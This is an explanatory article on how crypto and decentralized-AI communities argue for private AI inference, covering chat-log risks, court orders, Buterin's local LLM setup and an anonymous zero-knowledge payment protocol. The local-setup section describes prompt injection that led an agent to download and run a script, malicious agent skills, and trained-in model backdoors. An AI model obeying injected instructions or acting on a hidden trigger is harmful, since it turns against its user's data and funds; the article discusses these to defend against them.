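# How crypto and decentralized-AI communities argue for private AI inference

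## Why stored AI conversations are seen as a honeypot

Inference means running a trained AI model on an input, called a prompt, to produce an answer. Inference is private when only the user can read the prompt, including any attached files. Most people use AI through a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which runs the model on its own computers and so receives every prompt. Many people in the cryptocurrency world consider this a mistake because they think no company or state should be able to read what a person asks an AI model.

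The view has a history. In the 1990s the cypherpunks, a loose movement of programmers, held that cryptography would protect individuals from governments and companies more reliably than law. Bitcoin and later Ethereum applied the idea to money: thousands of independent computers keep the ledger, so users need not trust a bank. People from the same circles now propose running AI models at home, paying for remote models without giving a name, and renting computers whose owners cannot see what runs on them. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum, has developed the case furthest. It rests on the claim that a store of AI conversations is a honeypot, meaning a collection of data so valuable that it attracts everyone who could seize, steal or misuse it. (In computer security the word usually means a decoy.)

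### What a provider receives and keeps

A chatbot app encrypts each prompt before sending it to the provider's servers. The encryption prevents the user's internet service provider or the owner of a café's wireless network from reading the prompt, but an ordinary AI provider decrypts it on arrival because the model works on readable text. The model retains nothing between requests, so the server gives it the earlier conversation again each time, along with any files and any notes saved from past chats. All of this therefore passes through the company's machines as plain text, even if the company stores none of it.

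Providers don't need to store a conversation to generate answers, but they usually save prompts and answers so that users can reopen a conversation, staff can investigate abuse and, in some cases, engineers can train later models. This record, which also shows who sent each prompt, is called the log. ChatGPT keeps a chat in the user's history until the user deletes it, and OpenAI's standard policy is to erase it within 30 days of deletion. Some business customers have contracts under which OpenAI retains nothing.

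Software reads far more of this material than people do. According to Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026), the company's Safeguards Team runs detection and monitoring systems to enforce its usage rules, and Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. Some of those bans presumably had nothing to do with what users typed, since the rules also limit which countries people may use the service from. Software also summarizes what it reads. The security writer Bruce Schneier quotes a prompt that makes ChatGPT print its summary of a paying user who has allowed it to reference past chats. The headings include notable topics from past conversations, "helpful user insights" and data about the person's use of the product.

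### From chat logs to power over people

Stored AI conversations are seen as a honeypot partly because people tell a chatbot much more than the few words they type into a search engine. They share symptoms, family quarrels or draft contracts, and often their reasoning about what to do next. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Defending Human Agency in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) describes the persistent logs as "evidentiary gold" for litigators and as material from which a government can reconstruct a person's intent.

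AI agents add to the stored record because they need access to email, files and payment accounts to act for their users. In April 2025, Buterin expected products to go further by "passively collecting your internet browsing patterns, email and chat history, biometric data", as quoted in CryptoSlate's *Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin calls for stronger privacy protections*. One company then holds all of this data for all of its customers. Proponents of private inference conclude that the records should not exist, because anyone who runs that company, compels it or breaks into it learns a great deal about many people at once and gains power over them.

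That conclusion goes much further than wanting companies to look after the records well, and Buterin reached it in stages. His November 2023 essay "My techno-optimism" covers technology broadly, from its benefits to the risk that AI causes human extinction, and discusses state surveillance as one of the dangers. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, reproduces the passage on surveillance. Buterin argued that modern transport had removed distance as a limit on centralized power, which partly led to the totalitarian empires of the 1940s. Governments were still limited by attention, because they didn't have enough people to watch everybody, but he argued that AI removes this limit too. If 500 employees at OpenAI could serve over a hundred million customers, then a political elite of 500, or a board of five, might "maintain an iron fist over an entire country". With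 surveillance to gather the information and AI to interpret it, Buterin wrote, "there may be no place to hide".

The same essay introduced d/acc, a programme to speed up technologies that defend people and spread power, rather than technology in general. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential. Buterin objected that too many plans for saving the world give a small group extreme and opaque power in the hope that the group will use it wisely.

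People outside crypto have since made the same point about surveillance. During Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the US government over domestic surveillance, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief, quoted at length in *I want the deal that the US government got*. They warned of systems that monitor and act on "the behavior of an entire population continuously and in real time". Chat logs could be one input to such a system, alongside cameras, phones and bank records, but they are unusually easy for a machine to interpret because users have already put their thoughts into words.

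Nielsen, a sympathetic reader, notes that Apple, Google and Microsoft know far more about him than the Stasi knew about East Germans, but do not behave like the Stasi. He finds the usual explanations unconvincing (that Apple has no police, that customers can leave) and treats the matter as an open puzzle. The puzzle is a problem for the honeypot argument, which infers misuse from the ability to misuse. A defender can answer that the argument concerns what happens once control of the data changes hands, and that twenty years of tolerable behaviour by three firms is weak evidence about that. This answer is reasonable, but it makes private inference a precaution against a future event, so the argument must also consider the drawbacks of taking that precaution.

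Buterin was once less committed to privacy. In remarks reposted by moera-blog in *Vitalik Buterin on privacy*, he recalls thinking that in a well-run society it was probably best for everyone to see everything. He saw privacy tools mainly as a way to get around silly rules and to stop the government from being the only one able to see everything. He writes, "I'm considerably more pro-privacy than I was a few years ago."

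Buterin sets out his later position most fully in "Why I support privacy" (April 2025), whose three headings the Taiwanese outlet BlockTempo summarises as freedom, order and progress. On freedom, he describes a stranger in Chiang Mai who photographed him and posted the picture. The picture revealed nothing secret, but he argues that other people can always misread or exploit what they see a person do. He says order depends on privacy because institutions such as the secret ballot need it. Without it, bribes and threats would outweigh the voter's judgment. Progress depends on privacy because people will not share medical data that they expect to leak.

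Buterin argues that government back doors are risky even if only authorised agencies are meant to have access, because private companies often hold the data, insiders sell it illegally, hackers take it, and a new regime inherits it. In his view, the safest course is not to collect it centrally at all. Users should keep control of their data on their own devices, and cryptography should release only the statistics that society needs. The Daily Hodl's *Vitalik Buterin Says Rise of AI Means Need for Crypto Privacy* (2025), which quotes him at length, shows that he accepts some limits to privacy and gives large corporations and powerful individuals as examples. He worries about an imbalance in which the most powerful people and nations get data on everyone and "everyone else will see close to nothing".

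Buterin's most recent essay on concentrated power, *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), has little to do with chat logs, but it shows what he distrusts. It responds to the essayist Scott Alexander, who had defended a "Plan C" for advanced AI. In Buterin's summary, AI companies that care about safety widen their lead over those that do not, pause together when the technology becomes really dangerous, make one system as safe as they can, and release it just before their rivals catch up. Alexander still supports advocacy for a global pause, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Buterin objects that Plan C works only if the good people are in charge, and every contestant believes it is the good one. He borrows a test from Alexander's older writing, which is to act in ways that would improve the world if everybody did the same. According to EconoTimes'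 *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), he argues that several laboratories pursuing the plan at once would see each other as threats and start an arms race. His alternative combines publicly available models, distributed defences, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders. He claims only "medium confidence in all of this".

A company that asks customers to trust it with their conversations is making the same request on a smaller scale. Buterin's answer is similar too, which is to build the system so that it doesn't matter who can be trusted.

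### Courts and police

The best-documented test of the premise is the copyright case that The New York Times brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. The newspaper wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of what the model reproduces. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have erased, including chats that users had already deleted. The requirement to keep preserving new chats ended in September 2025, but in November the court ordered the company to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI protested in a filing that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted, but a district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

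In July 2026 the newspapers asked for sanctions against OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they accused OpenAI of deleting conversation logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools for searching its training data and ChatGPT's outputs. On the Russian site iXBT, Darth Sahara (2026), in *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик*, adds that they also complained that the data they received was unfit for analysis. In early November 2026 publishers claiming rights in 10.8 million works were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

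The users were bystanders, which is important to the honeypot argument. Nobody suspected them of anything, but their conversations became evidence because the records existed and were relevant to a dispute between other parties. Removing names limits the harm, although people often identify themselves in their prompts. The July motion also shows a problem with relying on prompt deletion, because once a lawsuit is under way, a company that erases logs to protect its users may be accused of destroying evidence.

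Police requests work differently because they concern particular accounts. Under its December 2025 policy, OpenAI (2025) gives US authorities the content of chats only on a valid warrant or its equivalent, except in emergencies. A subpoena, which is easier to get, is enough for a name or an email address. Users have few grounds for resisting a warrant. As Loeb & Loeb explain, the Fifth Amendment protects people from compelled testimony but not from seizure of the contents of documents they wrote voluntarily, and the European Court of Human Rights makes a similar exception. The same would apply to a chat history on the user's own laptop. Storing it there changes whom the police must approach, but there is still something for them to read as long as a log exists.

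OpenAI's disclosures show a steep rise in government requests for user data. The Series starts with its *Report on Government Requests for User Data* for the second half of 2024, and continues with the edition for the second half of 2025 and the early 2026 figures in *Trust & transparency*. Anthropic's *Government Requests Report* covers the second half of 2025. Anthropic reported no requests for the first half of that year.

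| Company and period | Content requests | Non-content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 13 | 57 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 75 | 224 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 2 | 20 | 0 |

Content requests to OpenAI grew about elevenfold in a year and a half. This trend supports the claim that logs attract investigators, although some of the growth must reflect a larger number of users. In the second half of 2025, the company disclosed data in 62 of 75 cases, affecting 84 accounts. These totals are too small to support claims of mass access, and an ordinary user's chance of being affected is tiny.

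The table omits some channels. US law lets companies report national security demands only in broad bands, and OpenAI reported 0 to 249 for late 2025. OpenAI initiates far more disclosures itself. Between January and June 2026, it sent 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child sexual exploitation, about 160 for every government request it received in that period. Few people would want these reports to stop, but a provider that cannot read prompts cannot make them. The misuse of anonymous AI is itself a serious objection to proposals for private inference.

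### Theft and commercial use

Warrant requirements and company policies don't stop thieves. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found a database of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek open to the internet, with more than a million log lines that included chat histories. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz warned the company, but it is unclear whether anyone else had copied the data. Laws and contracts can punish this kind of carelessness afterwards, but the damage depends on how much the company had stored and whether the thief can decrypt it. A thief can also break into a home computer, but would get only one person's conversations.

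Commercial use is the opposite case, because the threat is the company holding the data. According to BlockTempo's summary, Buterin expects companies to use AI to charge different people different prices and to predict and steer their behaviour. Contracts and statutes address this danger fairly well, because the company is known, has assets and wants to keep its customers, so a court can hold it to its promises. The weak point is resale. MLex's *ACLU, others support Anthropic's US challenge to security risk label* (2026) reports on a June 2026 brief in which the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups told a federal judge that US privacy law lags "decades behind the technology" and that agencies collect Americans' data in bulk partly by buying it. A company that may sell data to anyone may sell it to the police, and counts of government requests don't include purchases.

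### A promise against a technical guarantee

Much of this seems to call for better rules and shorter retention rather than new cryptography. A provider that erases logs after a few days holds little that a thief could steal or a court could demand. Contracts can forbid training and resale, and legislators can require a warrant for chat content and ban its purchase. Existing remedies are already in heavy use. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) records 751,976 deletion requests worldwide in 2024, and the company carried out 98 percent of them wholly or in part. OpenAI's (2026) process for civil subpoenas includes notifying the user before disclosure, where the law allows it.

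People who build privacy technology also argue for rules. Narula (2025), who works on some of these tools, told a privacy summit in Washington that the technology is not enough by itself and probably needs thoughtful policy alongside it. She gave the example of the encrypted messenger Signal with disappearing messages switched on, where the encryption doesn't help if a participant takes a screenshot.

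The crypto side answers that all of these protections are promises, which the company can change or someone with authority can override, and that neither risk applies to data nobody collected. In August 2025 Anthropic extended retention from 30 days to up to five years for consumers who let it train on their chats. According to the policy tracker ConductAtlas, the company also replaced its January 2026 privacy policy with one that it published on June 8 and put into force a month later. Judge Wang overrode such a promise in May 2025, when users who had deleted their chats had every reason to think they would be gone within 30 days. A preservation request does the same for a single account. Anthropic says US agencies can ask it to keep a user's data for 90 days while they seek a warrant, and that it received seven such requests in late 2025.

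A technical guarantee here means a design that leaves the provider unable to read prompts, so the user's privacy does not depend on the provider's intentions or on who gives it orders. I would describe the difference in less absolute terms than its advocates do, if only because designs can change too. A provider can ship new software, and a legislature can order it to start collecting prompts. But such a change affects only prompts sent after it is made, whereas an order to hand over stored logs can expose years of past conversations. This is a real advantage against compelled disclosure and theft. A well-enforced law would protect users nearly as well against commercial misuse, with less burden on them.

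### Liability, a soft pause and the accelerationists

These arguments are compatible with some regulation of AI. In *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, the translated version of "d/acc: one year later", Buterin (2025) considers which rules he would support if superintelligence were only a few years away. Critics from the AI safety community had told him that defensive technology would come too late in that case.

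Buterin's first choice is liability. He thinks users should answer for the harm they do with AI, because they decide how to use it and because rules aimed at them create less pressure for closed models and identity checks. He concedes that a user may be poor or anonymous, which leaves victims with nobody to sue, so he also considers liability for deployers and developers. He suggests making the owners of hacked equipment liable too, to give everyone a reason to secure it. Relying on liability is in some tension with the rest of his programme, because better private inference makes it harder to identify the user responsible.

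If liability were not enough, Buterin would back a "soft pause", the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI hardware would carry a trusted chip that lets it run only after receiving a signature each week from each of three international bodies, at least one without military ties. The signatures would not be specific to a device, so the bodies could not keep a favoured data centre running while stopping the others. Buterin wants no spy chips or off switches in laptops, so consumer hardware would be exempt, and people could still run AI on their own computers during a pause. He regards liability and the pause as ways to buy time, because what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later.

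Guillaume Verdon would reject the pause. Verdon, a physicist who runs the chip company Extropic, co-founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc. The movement holds that competition should drive AI forward as fast as possible and that regulation is the main danger because it hands control to governments and a few large firms. Buterin shares the fear of concentrated control but disagrees about how to prevent it. He argues in the 2025 essay that speed and decentralization without defence produce a world in which attack is easy, disaster is a constant risk, and somebody sooner or later takes power as everyone's protector. He also criticizes enthusiasts for "decentralized AI", many of whom he thinks pay too little attention to defence.

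## Running models on one's own computer

Local inference means running a model on hardware the user controls, so that no provider receives the prompt. It requires an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) anyone can download. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the parameters of their best models secret, so users cannot run those models locally.

In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*, Buterin (2026) describes the system he built for himself. (An LLM, or large language model, is the type of AI behind chatbots.) He wrote the post because people were moving from chatbots to agents, which work on a task for a long time and use many tools. Encrypted messaging had only just become normal, and he feared people would undo that progress on privacy by sharing every part of their lives with cloud AI. He warns readers not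 to copy his tools and assume they are secure.

He names six risks:

- The operator of a remote model receives private data and can later use or sell it.
- Data leaks by other routes, such as search queries.
- Text from outside hijacks the model and turns it against its user, for example to send away coins or files.
- The model sends private data to the wrong place by accident.
- The model's developer has trained a backdoor into it, a hidden behaviour that serves the developer when a trigger sets it off.
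- Ordinary software has bugs and backdoors. Buterin expects AI to help here, because it can write small custom programs that replace large ones from third parties.

Moving the model onto a laptop deals only with the remote operator. The other parts of the system are there for the remaining risks.

### One request, step by step

If Buterin asks his laptop to read a friend's email about a technical proposal, look up the background and send a reply, the request goes to an agent program called pi. Pi passes it to llama-server, a background program on the same machine that runs the model. He mostly used Qwen3.5 35B, a 35-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Software written for OpenAI's or Anthropic's models can generally use llama-server instead.

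The model only produces text. When that text includes a request for a tool, pi runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again, until the task is finished. Short text files called skills describe how each tool works.

Buterin runs pi inside a sandbox, where programs can access only the files in one folder and whatever else he has explicitly allowed. He also chooses which other programs on the laptop they can contact.

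For background information, the agent can first search a folder that holds a copy of all Wikipedia articles and the technical manuals he uses often. The folder works offline, such as on an aeroplane, and when it contains the answer, the agent doesn't send the question to a search engine. Otherwise, the agent searches the web through SearXNG, which combines results from many search engines.

The agent can reach Buterin's email only through a separate messaging program he wrote, which also has access to his Signal account. Through this program, the agent can read messages and send them to Buterin himself. If it tries to message anyone else, a window opens and the message is sent only if he approves it. He recommends the same arrangement for Ethereum wallets, perhaps letting the agent spend up to $100 a day without approval.

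Buterin calls this a new kind of two-factor confirmation, with the human and the model as the two factors. He tested it by asking the model to send a scam email. The model refused the first time and warned him the second time. He hopes that people and models make different mistakes, so that requiring both to agree is much safer than relying on either alone. That seems right for rare, important actions, but a person who approves dozens of routine messages a day will probably stop reading them.

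### Speed, and what failed

Buterin measured speed in tokens per second. A token is a piece of text, usually a little shorter than an English word.

| Machine | Memory for the model | Qwen3.5 35B | Qwen3.5 122B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop with Nvidia 5090 | 24 GB | 90 | does not fit |
| Laptop with AMD Ryzen AI Max Pro | 128 GB | 51 | 18 |
| Nvidia DGX Spark (small desktop machine) | 128 GB | 60 | 22 |

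He finds anything below 50 too annoying to be worth it and considers 90 ideal. The larger model fell below 50 on every machine he tried.

Memory size and speed explain most of the differences in the table. Local users usually compress a model to about four bits per parameter, so a model with 35 billion parameters takes up roughly 18 GB and one with 122 billion takes up roughly 61 GB. The Nvidia laptop has room for only the smaller model. It runs that model fastest because a computer must read parameters from memory for every token, and the 5090's memory, though small, is very fast.

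The 35B model wrote a flashcard app and a game of Snake on the first try. It failed when Buterin asked for a function in Vyper, a specialised programming language, that maps data to a point on BLS-12-381, an elliptic curve used in Ethereum's cryptography. After repeatedly asking the model to fix its mistakes, he went back to writing the code by hand, then sent the problem to Claude, which solved it immediately. The local model also gave the walking distance from Paris to Rome and back as 312.5 km, when it is 2,768 km. A local imitation of OpenAI's Deep Research, which writes reports from hundreds of searches, gave him bland answers, and pi with a plain search tool did better.

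Buterin concludes that laptops, including much weaker ones, and even phones can already handle "bounded" tasks such as transcription, translation, summarizing and correcting spelling. Transcription may work better locally, because the software can use private files to guess what the speaker meant. Programming and other intellectual work still often need a stronger remote model. In his example, using one revealed little about him, because a function for a public cryptographic standard contains nothing personal. A doctor asking a remote model a difficult question about a patient would reveal much more.

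### Why local does not mean private or safe

A model on a laptop still needs information from elsewhere, and search queries alone can reveal an illness or a planned purchase. Buterin makes fewer searches because he keeps a Wikipedia folder on his computer. As of April, he was not yet sending his remaining searches through Tor, a network that hides where a request comes from, and he asked somebody to build a tool to do this.

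Malicious instructions are harder to stop because a language model receives its user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts are instructions to follow. Buterin cites a demonstration in which the security firm HiddenLayer told OpenClaw, a popular agent program, to summarize some web pages, one of which contained instructions to download and run a script. He also quotes a finding that about 15 percent of the OpenClaw skills examined contained malicious instructions. These attacks work just as well on an agent whose model runs on the user's own computer.

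Buterin's approval window stops a hijacked agent from emailing his messages to a stranger, but an agent that can also search the web could leak the same text in a search query. To prevent this, he suggests showing private messages only to AI processes without internet access. That would complicate the email request above, because one process would have to read the friend's message and another would have to look up the background.

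The model itself may also contain a backdoor. Buterin points out that almost all open models are open-weight but not open-source, meaning that people can download the parameters but not the data and methods that produced them. Nobody can rule out a hidden trigger by reading billions of parameters. The model cannot contact its maker by itself, since it acts only through the tools that the agent program provides, so the sandbox and the approval window limit the damage. These protections help less if the model writes subtly insecure code that the user later runs elsewhere.

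### How far laptop models trail the best ones

Open models have improved quickly since April. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured their lag by how long it had been since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI reported in May that open models had trailed by an average of four months since January. Its *Open-weight models* gives a gap of six to seven months for cybersecurity skills in October.

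These figures are of little use for judging laptops, because the models concerned are far too large to run on one. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). Even at four bits each, the parameters would take up about 1.4 terabytes, eleven times the memory of Buterin's larger machines. The ways around this limit are slow. *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model* (Ferreira, 2026) describes software that runs a model of that size with 25 GB of memory, which means keeping nearly all of the model on disk.

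In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on one top gaming graphics card matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. This is the latest estimate of the lag in months for consumer hardware. Epoch AI added that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer, because small models are more likely to be optimized for particular tests.

Test scores since then suggest rapid progress. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open model that would run on the most expensive MacBook Pro, which had 128 GB of memory throughout. Its score on Artificial Analysis' main index rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026. The article describes this as intelligence doubling every 10.7 months, but a model with twice the score isn't twice as intelligent in any clear sense. The scores also come from uncompressed versions of the models, and compression typically lowers a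 score by one to three points.

In August 2026 Alibaba released Qwen3.8 27B, which scored 52 on Artificial Analysis' index and ranked first among 135 open models of similar size, according to its page *Qwen3.8 27B*. The investor Tunguz notes that it scored one point higher than GLM-5.2, an open model with 753 billion parameters. In a talk that AI Engineer (2026) wrote up, Ahmad Osman had predicted that a single 5090 graphics card would run a model at GLM-5.2's level in late 2027. He called this forecast conservative, and by that index it came true more than a year early.

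People who use the model praise it but make narrower claims. In *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, Willison (2026) asked it to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, his usual test. It took 21 minutes and produced the best such drawing he had seen from a local model. Nearly nine tenths of the tokens were reasoning, text that the model generates before its answer. With reasoning off, the drawing took just over two minutes and was clearly worse. The slow run averaged about 20 tokens a second, well below Buterin's threshold, so a small model that makes up for its size with long reasoning is most tedious to use on home hardware. Pedal Assist Coding's *Qwen 3.8* (2026) ranks the model's programming between that of Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet, Anthropic's smaller models, and below that of Claude Opus. In a comment that Willison (2026) reposted, Georgi Gerganov,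 who started the project behind llama-server, said he used the previous version almost daily, but for "small mundane tasks".

Developers are also working on speed. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 125 billion parameters, about as many as the model that ran too slowly for Buterin, but uses only 6 billion of them for each token. In *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, Willison (2026) describes running compressed versions of it on a DGX Spark. In *Thinking Machines Ships Inkling 2 Mini*, Faisal (2026) reports on an American model from November that needs only a Mac with 32 GB of memory. It scores higher on coding than Qwen3.8 27B and costs about a sixth as much per task. More of Buterin's programming would probably stay on his laptop today than in April. Closed models have also improved, and people who want the best available help will still find it there.

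### Cost and scarce memory

Matching those closed models at home is very expensive. In *Conversations-32*, the newsletter writer figue compares a Claude subscription at $2,400 a year with about $250,000 of hardware for a comparable local system. Over five years, the hardware costs roughly 20 times as much as the subscription, before electricity and maintenance. Renting a large open model is also cheap. Moonshot charges $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so $250,000 would buy 25 billion output tokens.

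Buterin's kind of system costs far less, but it doesn't save money either. Epoch AI priced a desktop 5090 card at just under $2,500 in 2025. The median price for renting a laptop-sized open model is 15 cents per million output tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' figures. Running nonstop at Buterin's 90 tokens a second, the card would take almost six years to produce $2,500 worth of text. People who already own a suitable laptop pay only for electricity, but anyone else is mostly paying for privacy and independence.

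Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objects that running models at home also wastes scarce memory. *Sam Altman Absolutely Hates the Idea of People Running Their Own AI* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes an October 2026 podcast in which he called it "quite terrible" for everybody to keep part of the world's limited memory in their own computers. He argued that when memory is short, it should go to the cloud, where it can be in use all the time.

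Altman is right that servers are more efficient. A home computer that answers twenty prompts a day leaves its memory idle most of the time, whereas a server can use one copy of a model to answer many people at once. But he sells the server-based alternative, and Tangermann attributes the high price of memory to the AI boom. The objection is also weaker for small models, because a 17 GB file fits in the memory of many good laptops. Most importantly, it leaves out privacy, which is the reason for running models locally. Buterin treats privacy as non-negotiable and accepts that the computer will often sit idle.

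For people who cannot afford such a machine, Buterin suggests that a group of friends buy one together, put it somewhere with a fixed internet address and connect to it remotely. Sharing would partly answer Altman's objection, since several people would keep the memory busier than one. It would also weaken privacy, because whoever administers the machine could normally read what the others ask, and some people would rather a stranger at OpenAI saw their questions about their marriage than a friend did. But the machine would be a very small honeypot for attackers. The group would still be limited to models that fit on the machine, and for a task like the elliptic-curve function they might well have to send the prompt to a company.

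## Paying for remote AI without being identified

Anyone who needs a stronger model than a laptop can run has to send the prompt to somebody else's computer, and the payment usually reveals who sent it. AI companies normally charge by use for their APIs, the channels through which programs send requests to a service. In February 2026, Davide Crapis, who leads the Ethereum Foundation's work on decentralized AI, and Buterin published *ZK API Usage Credits*, which proposes a way to pay anonymously.

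Crapis and Buterin argue that paying with a card or signing up with an email address ties every request to a real person. A blockchain payment for each request needs no account, but they say it is slow, expensive, and traceable on the public ledger. Crapis and Buterin want a user to deposit money once and then make thousands of requests that the provider cannot connect to the user or to each other.

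Unlinkability means that a provider cannot tell which requests came from the same person. It matters even if the provider never learns a name. One participant in the discussion under the proposal imagined somebody who asks an AI about a local restaurant and later, in a separate chat, how to overthrow the Iranian government. A provider that can link the two requests could use the first to help locate the person who sent the second.

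The provider still reads every prompt, because hiding the content requires a different technology, such as the sealed hardware known as a TEE. Requests are unlinkable only if they belong to different conversations, since each request within a chat includes the earlier messages. Notes saved from past chats would also link those chats if they were sent with new requests.

### From deposit to refund

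The protocol uses five quantities:

- k, the user's secret key
- D, the deposit
- C_max, the most that one request can cost
- i, the number of the ticket that the user spends on a request, counted from 0
- R, the total of the refunds received so far

The user's software chooses a key, k, and computes its hash, a kind of fingerprint that nobody can use to recover the key. It sends the hash and the deposit to a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain, and the contract adds the hash to a public list of depositors.

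To send a prompt, the software takes the next unused ticket and attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here it shows that the user holds the key behind some hash on the list, that the provider really signed the refunds, and that the money covers every ticket up to this one:

(i + 1) · C_max ≤ D + R

The provider learns that one of the depositors can pay, but not which one or how much that person has left. It answers the prompt, works out the actual cost and signs a refund for the rest of C_max. Refunds are necessary because nobody knows in advance how long an answer will be.

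Suppose D is $100 and C_max is $0.20. Without refunds, the user can make 500 requests. If each request actually costs $0.05, the provider refunds $0.15 every time. Tickets are numbered from 0, so a user about to spend ticket i holds i refunds, and the condition becomes 0.20 · (i + 1) ≤ 100 + 0.15 · i. This holds up to i = 1,996, so the user can make 1,997 requests. They cost $99.85 in total, and the remaining $0.15 is less than the $0.20 required for another request.

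The proof for the last of those requests has to check 1,996 signed refunds. Crapis and Buterin therefore offer a second version, in which the provider adds each refund to an encrypted running total without being able to read it. The user's software keeps that total instead of every signed refund.

### Why reusing a ticket exposes the key

A provider that doesn't know its customers needs another way to stop them from spending a ticket twice. Each request therefore carries a nullifier, a code computed from the key and the ticket number. The code looks random, but the same ticket always produces the same code, so the provider can keep a list of spent tickets.

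The request also reveals one point on the line y = k + a · x, where k is the secret key, the slope a is computed from the key and the ticket number, and x is a hash of the prompt. One point does not reveal the key, because infinitely many lines pass through it, but a second prompt on the same ticket reveals another point, and two points determine the line. If k = 7 and a = 3, for example, the two prompts might give the points (2, 13) and (5, 22). The slope is then (22 − 13) / (5 − 2) = 3, and the key is 13 − 3 · 2 = 7. A real system uses enormous numbers. Anyone who works out the key can take the deposit, which blockchain developers call slashing.

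Honest users reveal only one point per line because each ticket has its own slope. Resending the same prompt after a dropped connection is also harmless because it produces the same point.

A user whose key is exposed loses anonymity as well as the deposit. Every nullifier depends only on the key and a ticket number, so anyone with the key can compute them all and find that user's requests in the provider's logs. Software that restores an old backup and starts counting from an earlier ticket could accidentally expose an honest user in this way, and police could use the key from a seized laptop to identify its owner's requests. The provider still holds a honeypot of prompts, and the key can link one user's prompts to their name.

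### Objections to the payment system

The deposit itself is public. A participant in the *ZK API Usage Credits* thread pointed out that a transfer of 100 digital dollars (USDC) reveals that the address's owner is about to use private AI. The exchange that sold the coins usually knows who that owner is. If a new anonymous customer appears minutes later and few other people have deposited recently, the connection is easy to guess. The participant suggested hiding the deposit behind a zero-knowledge proof too, and another participant was already building a prototype that takes payment from a shielded pool, where many people's money mixes before anyone spends it.

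Some alternatives don't use a blockchain. Anonymous Credit Tokens, a draft from the Internet Research Task Force (2025), describes credits that a company can issue but can't link to a customer when they are spent. A customer who spends only part of a credit gets the rest back as a new credit that is also anonymous. LLM-Tor, a small open-source project, sells tokens that its server signs without seeing them. The buyer later redeems them over the Tor network, so the server can't tell whose they are. In both systems the seller knows who bought credits, but the purchase isn't on a public ledger.

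Users might also cheat by slashing themselves. The participant 4aelius raised the problem, and another, who had worked on the Bitcoin payment network Lightning, explained it. The provider cannot collect its money after every request, because that would bring back a blockchain payment for each one. If it collects after every ten, a user can make nine requests, deliberately reuse a ticket, which exposes the user's key, and race to recover the deposit with that key. One suggestion was to lock slashed money for a while so that the provider can claim its share first. This seems workable, because the exposed key also identifies the nine unpaid requests, but it adds a dispute procedure to a system meant to settle automatically.

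Refunds also require users to trust the provider, which alone reports what a request cost. An anonymous user cannot dispute the figure without coming forward. If the provider in the example refunded 10 cents instead of 15, the deposit would last for 999 requests instead of 1,997. In the *ZK API Usage Credits* thread, omarespejel, a former machine learning engineer at Hugging Face, proposed dropping refunds. Users would choose an output limit from a short list, such as 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, and pay a flat price for it. Requests with the same limit would look identical on the bill, and the provider would have no refund to misreport. The engineer estimated the cost of the unused tokens at 20 to 40 percent.

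Another participant put it at about 100 times the actual cost. They needed a budget of more than $5 to send a request to GPT-5.2 through a reseller, although the average request cost about a cent. The two estimates are for different kinds of work. Someone translating a sentence can choose a small class and waste little, but with a proof or a piece of research, they can't know whether the model will use a hundred tokens of reasoning or a hundred thousand. Without refunds, they would have to pay for the most expensive case every time. AI is increasingly used for such unpredictable tasks, so the refunds are probably worth their complexity.

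### Hiding the route and the details

Even with a perfect payment system, the traffic still contains clues. According to the engineer omarespejel, a server can link many requests from the same user by comparing the length of the answer, the delay before the first token and the total time. He or she also cited a flaw in vLLM, a popular program for running models, that the developers have since fixed. Response times revealed almost perfectly whether two requests began with the same text. Such a flaw matters more when the server isn't supposed to see the prompts, because a provider that reads them can already tell whether two begin alike.

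The engineer found a more serious leak in the second version of the protocol. The provider would recognise the encrypted total it had signed for the previous request, and a short simulation recovered each user's whole chain of requests. The specification now requires the user's software to disguise the total before every request.

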